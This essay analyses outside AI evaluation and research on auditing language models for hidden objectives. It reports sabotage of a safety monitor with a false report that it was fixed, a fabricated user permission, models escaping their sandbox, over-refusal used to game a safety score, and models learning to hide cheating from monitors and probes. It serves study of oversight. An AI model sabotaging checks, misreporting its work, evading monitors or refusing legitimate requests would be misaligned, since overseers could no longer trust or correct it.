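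Tomek Korbak argued that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, so he had direct knowledge. He also had a grievance, because OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees before the pilot. The company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

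Less than three weeks into the pilot, Apollo publicly complained about it. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Mercer, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Nightingale's researchers thought such limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called the statement a "mischaracterization" of the access OpenAI had first intended to give and said discussions were continuing.

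It is too early to say who is right, since an initial stage with narrow access could lead to a broader one. But if Meinke's description is accurate and the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could barely begin on three of its four questions, because one part of one model's training contains little evidence about tests or internal use. The dispute also shows how much power the company has in a voluntary arrangement. Apollo can complain publicly and report what it could not examine, but it cannot make OpenAI grant more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that the pledges might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

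### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, studied the last of those conditions on a large scale. The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

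The team then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For 154 findings, or 86%, the team found no such response. The team documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

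The 86% figure may include problems that companies addressed, because the study counted only responses with an explicit attribution. A company may fix a flaw quietly because an admission could help someone suing it, or it may already have known about the flaw from its own tests. The study could also count only published findings, so it missed any that a contract kept private. The true rate of response could be much higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can establish it from public evidence, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to fund more tests.

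Companies' documented responses covered only 25 of 179 findings, or 14%, which suggests that extra testing is poor value if nobody follows up the results. Doubling that rate would produce as many additional responses as doubling the number of findings. Following up would often be cheaper, since an evaluator can ask the company what it changed and run the same test again. The Belfer team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal arrangements for access, responses, repairs, checking and follow-up.

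### Whom outsiders trust

An evaluator that takes no company money may still struggle to convince people it is independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. METR has attracted particular criticism. Paul Christiano, who helped start the project that became METR, recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and he is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

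METR says it takes no funding from the companies that build the leading models, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that OpenAI paid for a favourable result, but it doesn't remove personal ties or METR's need for access. People in the industry reply that AI research has always been a small community, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to judge what a model can do. They have a point, since an evaluator who has never seen a large training run is easier to mislead. A waiting period before someone assesses a former employer would reduce the problem without excluding people with that experience, and OpenAI's protocols for the embedded pilot have a heading for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

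Critics also point to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and whose members often worry about catastrophes from AI. A prior belief that AI is extremely dangerous might make an evaluator too alarmist, whereas friendship with AI companies might make it too lenient. These ties don't show whether a particular result is wrong. A second team with different sympathies could repeat a sample of the tests, as the technicians in Gujarat did, and disagreement between the teams would be much better evidence of bias than the evaluators' affiliations.

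Commercial firms offer themselves as an alternative. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out important things, such as how often a model writes insecure software and how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. The criticism is fair, and Booz Allen would also profit if clients acted on it.

Accreditation, in which an official body decides who is qualified to audit, would suit such firms as well. It would help buyers who can't judge an evaluator's technical skill, and it would raise *R*, because an auditor could lose its licence over a false clean report. But rules that reward size and long auditing experience would favour established firms and could shut out small nonprofits that know more about AI. Accreditation also does nothing about *q* if companies still choose among the accredited auditors.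 The state had already approved Gujarat's auditors, and most of their particulate readings for violating plants were still false.

A cheaper step is to make evaluators disclose their working conditions. Transluce will do this under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can see who paid and what the company withheld. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. A rival has the skill to find faults and no reason to hide them, but it also has a strong incentive to exaggerate them and to copy what it sees.

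### What companies still don't buy

Without being legally required to, OpenAI has let in evaluators who take no payment from it and can publicly say what it refused to show them. The argument that markets supply quantity but not independence is therefore too simple in one respect. Public alarm after July had made that kind of independence valuable to the company. If the alarm fades, OpenAI may withdraw the offer, and it can decline to renew a six-week pilot much more easily than a factory can avoid a compulsory audit.

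Charitable funding is now hardest to justify for ordinary pre-release tests, at least at the six companies that signed the accord. These companies want the results, can afford the tests, and have told the White House that they will hire someone to run them, so a charity that pays for the same tests mostly saves the companies money.

Nobody has committed to paying a separate team to repeat part of the December auditors' work, though re-checks were a central part of the experiment in Gujarat. If the six signatories each paid $5 million a year into a pool that none of them controlled, $3 million could fund re-checks and the other $27 million could pay auditors the companies had not chosen. The companies have little reason to set this up, because each would be paying to make its critics more independent. A charity could start a smaller version if the companies gave the second team access.

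Follow-up is also in short supply, and it depends less on access, because an evaluator can often repeat a published test on a model that is on sale without asking the developer. Charities could pay people to track how companies respond to serious findings and to retest models after a claimed repair. The results would help regulators and customers, and would give developers little help in making their models more capable.

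A well-funded evaluator can refuse a company's fee, but it must still accept the company's terms to access models used only internally. Funding therefore doesn't secure the right to publish findings about those models. Only the company's consent or a legal duty can change that, so a funder who cares about those models may do more good by paying for work on disclosure rules than for another evaluation.

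## How auditors look for hidden objectives

Assessors working inside OpenAI examine, among other things, whether its models covertly work against their developers. They can't learn this from a test of ability, because it depends on what a model is trying to do. A hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal when asked, is also easy to confuse with more ordinary faults.

A model that writes a program with a security hole has a hidden objective only if it left the hole in order to bring something about, such as easier access for a particular government, and gives a different reason when a reviewer asks. If nothing in its training taught it about such holes, it has made a mistake, and it will usually fix the code once someone points it out. If it leaves similar holes in many programs because its training data was full of them, it has a bias, a consistent tendency that serves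 no goal. If it can break into other people's systems through such holes, it has a dangerous capability, whether or not it ever does so.

The faulty program may look the same whatever the cause, so an auditor has to find out what else the model does. A hidden goal should also affect the model's behaviour in situations it wasn't trained for. For example, a model that secretly favours one government should also give slanted advice about sanctions against that government, which we wouldn't expect from a model that learned to write faulty code from old examples.

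### Why auditors can't simply ask

A model can lie about a hidden objective, and it may also be unable to describe its own motives. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted concerning behaviours in 56 models, then trained the models not to admit to them. Before this second stage, models that had learned a behaviour from example conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from documents did so on about 51%. The more effective of two kinds of training against confession reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

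The team also found that adjusting models' internal activity to make them more honest often led them to admit to misalignment they did not have. In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic described a more promising approach, an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The add-on also worked on models whose fine-tuning had been very different. But auditors still need some models with known flaws to check whether such reports are true.

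The same need arises when an audit finds nothing. Let *r* be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective. Let *d* be the share of hidden objectives that the audit detects, and *f* the share of innocent models that it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

*r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)]

Assuming *r* is 10% and the audit never flags a model without a hidden objective, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one to about 1% if the audit detects 90% of hidden objectives. If the audit detects only 35%, the chance is still about 7%.

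Researchers can't measure *d* on ordinary models because nobody knows which of them have hidden objectives. They therefore use auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Adding harmless models to the game lets researchers estimate *f*.

### The auditing game of 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. One team planted an objective concerning the reward model, which scores a model's answers in place of a person during RLHF. The team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe with chocolate in it. It then used made-up documents to teach Haiku that reward models really make these errors.

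The team then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five. The finished model also exploited those five and new errors that the team introduced during testing. The behaviours had nothing in common except that Haiku had learned they earn high scores, so the team had good reason to think it had planted a single goal, getting high scores from reward models, rather than dozens of separate habits. At first the model readily admitted to this goal, so the team trained it not to.

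Four teams of auditors investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had different levels of access to the model, and three of them could search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the underlying cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

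The three teams with training data gave correct answers, and the team without it failed. Four teams are too few to prove that the data explains the result. If one team had been bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. The successful teams' methods are better evidence. They found the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors, then either read the full list there or prompted the model for all its information on the subject.

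Conversation alone gave the auditors many clues but no explanation. The model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and said it added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the first words of its answer, the model sometimes revealed that it was deliberately avoiding mention of reward models. Anthropic also had it write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, and when it wrote as the user, it asked directly about the cause.

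The fastest team studied the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks it into "features" that are easier to interpret than single neurons. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found the important documents within 90 minutes. Anthropic at first thought this method had extracted hidden knowledge from the model, but later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well.

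The tool worked better than a search when the auditor started from an odd behaviour. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe turned up only more recipes. The tool showed that features related to reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This evidence comes much closer to establishing a motive than a list of odd behaviours.

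A few documents in the game's training data stated exactly what was wrong with the model, which gave auditors an unusually convenient solution. Anthropic warned that real training data may contain no such documents. Other faults can also be harder to detect from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which auditors with only that access failed to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

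### Automated auditors

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported on three AI agents that could play as often as needed. The first investigated the model from the earlier game, using conversation, searches of the training data and tools for studying the model's internals. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

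The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The third held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read many suspicious transcripts. The researchers developed and tested their investigator on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

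Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to cover a wider range of flaws. Its 14 behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, invented citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Some, such as becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation, are habits rather than goals, so the benchmark measures success at finding hidden behaviour in general. The team planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, varying how they trained the behaviour into the model and how they trained the model not to confess.

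An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because in a real audit somebody would also have to follow up every wrong guess.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
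| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI model supplying varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second AI model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

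The best techniques barely helped the agent until a second model handled much of the work. The agent never tried having the model continue raw text by itself in two thirds of the runs where it could. Some tools distracted it. In runs where it read Petri's results, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test theories from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

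The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it the "tool-to-agent gap". They used a fairly small model as the agent and expected better support to improve its results.

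How a model had learned its behaviour mattered as much as the auditor's tools. Averaged across tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess it. In that group, tools for studying a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one case, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words.

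On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average detection rate was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With a detection rate of 22%, an audit that found nothing would reduce a 10% chance of a hidden objective only to about 8%. A company that had checked its tools only on the easiest models would be far too confident in a clean result.

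### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Fine-tuning a model on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, but a goal that emerged gradually over a long training run might not leave such a concentrated trace. Researchers who plant a flaw also know what the audit should find, which nobody knows when auditing an ordinary model.

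*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows that a planted objective can leave a clear trace inside a model. The researchers gave two models small add-ons with odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or arguing for Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. They looked for internal features that a reference group of models could not account for. These features were on average 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued its objective as when it answered comparable harmless prompts, and suppressing them removed the behaviour completely. However, the researchers already had prompts that brought out each objective, and they used the resulting answers to find the features. This is better evidence that auditors can trace a suspected objective to its source than that they can discover one nobody suspects.

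Some planted flaws may be hard to find because the model barely shows them, and an auditor who misses one of these has made only a small mistake. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model did. Only seven passed. The paper's new detection method worked on all seven, but the screening had removed the models with the faintest behaviour, which would presumably have been the hardest to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from the Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

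### Three models trained to sabotage

Anyone who triggers an AuditBench model's flaw can see it. More worrying for an AI company is a model that works normally for customers but sabotages the company's own research. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would detect such a model. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to hide from auditors. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur stopped the crashes by disabling the monitor's detection of misbehaviour, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

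An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classify each of the five models as a saboteur or harmless. He got all five right, which would happen one time in 32 by coin toss. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and below 50% for each harmless model. Even the harmless models had some red flags that a full audit would have followed up.

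On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It rated individual conversations accurately and almost always noticed the sabotage in them, but this evidence disappeared in its averages and overall summary. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 out of 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is still only about 2.07. Bowman succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

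The comparison models made the task harder than it would normally be, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's products do. If the comparison had been with the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated auditor would have identified all three saboteurs by itself. But the sabotage had also spread to some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the task easier than intended by giving Bowman more chances to see it.

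The more serious limit is that these saboteurs acted openly at least some of the time. If a model did slightly worse work than it could, each failure would look like an honest mistake, and an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively. The experiment supports the claim that Anthropic would notice open sabotage, but provides little evidence about whether it would notice concealed sabotage.

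### Audits of models in use

Companies now run such audits on real models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the first time the company reviewed a model's alignment before employees could use it widely. The 24-hour review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The company called the model its best aligned so far, but warned that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

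The main audit had grown considerably by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions in which another model investigated Mythos 5.1, using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A separate judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose.

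Anthropic also monitored Fable 5.1's use inside the company and found some small-scale deception, but no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception. In one case, the model needed a user's approval before it could delete something, so it fabricated a quotation in which the user gave permission. The model was trying to finish the user's own task, so this is evidence of dishonesty but not of a hidden objective.

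Reviewing training was as informative for a fault that nobody had planted as it had been in the auditing game. Some computer-use exercises showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. In a later test with similar login screens, every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials in every run. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use exercises and found that about half either encouraged cheating or left room for it. It temporarily withdrew them from future training. The cause was spread across much of one type of training, so finding it is a very different task from finding the few documents that revealed the objective in the 2025 game.

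Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught several recent incidents that these internal tests missed. In one, Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The outside evaluator then discovered that Fable 5, already on sale, had done the same. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

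Searching is easier once auditors know what to look for. In a separate review of four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. Such a search gives some assurance about one known kind of failure, but it would miss a hidden objective that never involved the internet.

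Any audit of this type can miss very rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 1,000, the misbehaviour has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in an audit of 4,100 sessions. At one session in 10,000 the chance falls to 34%, and at one in 100,000 to 4%. A model with many millions of users would still misbehave often at these rates. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limitation of testing behaviour that more scenarios cannot remove.

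Using AI models as investigators and judges adds another uncertainty, since a judge might share the faults of the model it judges. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A human reviewer or another company's model could check a sample of the scores.

### Models that recognise an audit

An audit is also less informative if the model can detect it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internals for signs that it was treating an audit as a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these signs were linked to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

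cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The effect could be modest. If a model misbehaved in 1% of the sessions it took to be real and never in the 43% it took to be tests, the audit would report a rate of 0.57%. But if it misbehaved only when it was certain that nobody was testing it, the audit would report nothing at all. To find out, auditors could suppress the internal signs of recognition and see whether the model behaves worse, a method that Anthropic had already tried on Claude Mythos Preview.

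Auditors can also make their tests more realistic. Some sessions in Anthropic's September audit used copies of the company's own code and began from records of real work by its employees. This should make an audit harder to recognise, but a model that still recognises the test could pass every session and misbehave afterwards. Auditors therefore also need evidence from monitoring models while they do real work.

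## Whether auditing for hidden objectives is neglected, and what it gives developers

Much of the best-known public research on auditing comes from Anthropic. Its alignment blog features the 2025 auditing game, the automated agents that replayed it, AuditBench, the test with three trained saboteurs, and Petri and Bloom, two free tools that test models' behaviour in scenarios written by AI. A funder could conclude that auditing is already well covered, at least while Anthropic stays interested in it.

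But outside programmes helped to produce some of this work. Anthropic's paper on the auditing game has 35 authors, five of whom came from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a separate programme that trains safety researchers. If a charity supports a scholar who then works on an Anthropic paper, part of what looks like company research is outside effort. An estimate of *p*, the chance that companies would do the work without help, will therefore be too high if it is based only on Anthropic's publications.

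OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests the company developed with Apollo Research for models that pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Leading models from several companies behaved in ways consistent with this, and the two organisations tried an early method for reducing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Google DeepMind's publications are a poor guide to how much auditing it does, because it reportedly embargoes strategic papers.

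Two outside organisations, Apollo and Transluce, are examining OpenAI's models and tests from within, and university economists have begun to work out when audits deter an AI that can hide evidence. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute uses Petri, a tool produced by Anthropic's fellowship programme, as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. This government institute was therefore testing companies' models with software that one of them controlled. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to that nonprofit in May.

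### What companies would leave undone

Companies have good reasons to find the faults that bother their customers. OpenAI describes a method in which a reasoning model searches real conversations for signs, intentional or not, that the user reacted badly, and then works out what went wrong. This can uncover faults nobody expected, and no outsider has the data to do it on the same scale. But because the method depends on the user's reaction, it would probably miss a flaw that pleases the user or harms somebody else.

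The commercial case for finding rare flaws is much weaker. Suppose a model misbehaves in one session out of 100,000, customers hold a million sessions a day, and each bad session does $50 of damage. That is $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year, which wouldn't justify an expensive investigation. An audit would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, more than 70 times as many as Anthropic ran in its September audit. But if the same flaw led a model to weaken the safeguards on its successor, a single session could matter more than all the others.

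Companies also have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The researchers needed no access to OpenAI because they had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Their work probably led the company to disclose more than it had planned.

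Developers do publish some unwelcome findings without such pressure. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models and published the results. But in each case the companies decided what to look for and what to release.

| Auditing task | Commercial reason to do it | Present supply |
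|---|---|---|
| Finding faults that customers notice | Strong, because customers complain or leave | Good, using private records of how people use the product |
| Checking whether a model would sabotage its own developer | Fairly strong, because the company is the victim | Anthropic now does this before wide internal use |
| Finding rare or concealed goals | Weak until one causes an incident | Tools exist but do badly on the hardest planted flaws |
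| Publishing unfavourable findings | Weak, because of bad press and legal risk | Voluntary and selective |
| Letting outsiders investigate and publish | Weak, but stronger since July 2026 | Small pilots on the company's terms |

Another general-purpose tool for automated test conversations would add little, since Petri is free and several organisations already use it. Outside funding is most justified for the last three tasks in the table. Finding concealed goals is partly a scientific problem, which a university group could work on with open models such as those in AuditBench. The other two tasks depend more on access and on people willing to publish.

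### How an audit becomes part of training

A developer can use an audit to improve a model by tracing a fault to the training data and removing the cause, by trying many repairs and keeping whichever gets the best audit result, or by using the audit's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The more directly the audit shapes the model, the less a good result on the same audit proves about the model.

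When a developer traces misbehavior to its cause, the model has little chance to learn how to pass the test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI mixed incorrect answers into the training data of several models, which can make a model misbehave far beyond the subject of those answers. Features inside the models indicated a problem at points where the ordinary tests still showed 0% misalignment. With more incorrect data, the tests began to show it too. A developer could use this early signal to check its data without ever training the model to satisfy the detector.

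The best-documented example of trying many repairs is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents research ten safety problems, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and cheating on tasks, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, they read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results with each other. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

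The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five public tests of each problem. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*c* = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which a poor result on any one test lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

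The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten problems, according to Anthropic's summary. The top method for each problem also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Finally, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on the repaired models. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and talked to the model being tested, and another rated that model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every problem and conversation length. Nobody had chosen the methods by their Petri results, so this is fairly independent evidence that the behaviour had changed.

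### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human researchers.

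That comparison favors the agents. It sets their best method against the average human proposal. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60 to 70%. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not test and revise anything, whereas the agents had about 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

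The study is stronger evidence about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. For problems that already have good public tests, an outside funder who pays people to devise repairs now competes with much cheaper agents that any AI company can run itself. In the formula for the value of outside research, *p* for this kind of work should be high and *T* short.

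### Safety, product quality or capability

The repaired models gained little or no general ability. With the reported methods, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed level or rose on eight of the ten problems, and scores on school mathematics did so on seven. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The study rejected a method for losing capability only if the loss was statistically clear, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. By the before-and-after comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, this is a gain in safety with a small alignment tax. Customers would welcome a model that invents fewer facts, but they might not accept it if it also ignored more of their instructions.

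The research process could contribute more to AI capabilities than the repaired models. Agents that propose and test training methods can work on raising a math score as easily as an honesty score, and Anthropic has released the software. But leading companies already use AI agents in their own research, so they probably learned little from the release.

A more likely spillover is that companies finish alignment training sooner. In a further experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. If this result held up, a company could release a model earlier, provided alignment training was delaying the release.

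### Whether models learn to pass the audit

In the Opus experiment the agents were trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the 65% is much weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results. The model may have become better behaved, or it may have learned to give answers that Petri's judge scores well. Chen and colleagues rejected versions that seemed more aware of being tested or refused more harmless requests, though.

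The refusal check mattered in a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, where the agents again optimised a Petri score, this time covering ten kinds of behaviour. The highest-scoring version reached 48, largely by refusing more requests, including some it should have answered. The best acceptable version reached only 22. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. Choosing by audit score alone would have favoured a model that was less useful and only looked much safer.

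Optimising for a single test also produced narrow results. Agents that worked with only one test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads) closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second, similar test and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

A more serious danger is that the model keeps the bad behaviour and hides it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews experiments in which this happened. Penalising a model when its written reasoning reveals cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it. Models have also learned to evade probes of their internal activity, including probes that were not used in training. But in one set of experiments, some models became honest while others learned to conceal, depending on the strength of the detector, the pressure of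 training and how far training let the model drift from its original behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained the AuditBench models not to confess. A company could unintentionally cause the same concealment by rewarding a model for reassuring answers to an auditor's questions.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, explain in economic terms why heavier penalties may not deter a model that can hide its cheating. Suppose a model gains 1 point of reward by cheating, and an audit catches 5% of cheating and imposes a penalty of 100 points. The expected penalty is 5, so the model does better by being honest. If it can hide its cheating well enough to cut the chance of detection to 0.5%, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 and the model does better by cheating. The developer could restore the expected penalty to 5 by raising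 the penalty to 1,000, since nothing limits the size of penalties in training. But if the model can erase the evidence completely, no penalty is large enough, and the developer has to make cheating less rewarding or concealment harder. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden.

Using audit scores as rewards can even make the auditor less reliable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditing model using a Petri-derived score of how concerning its conversations looked, and the model learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by making half of the training cases harmless. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at auditing and raised very few false alarms.

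There is some evidence that optimising against tests can improve real behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new failures in a model built for long tasks, which the company's tests before internal use had missed. OpenAI turned these incidents into new tests, and says that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour once it was back in use. This is the company's own account, and it concerns actions that people had already noticed, so it doesn't show that the same approach works on a goal the model conceals.

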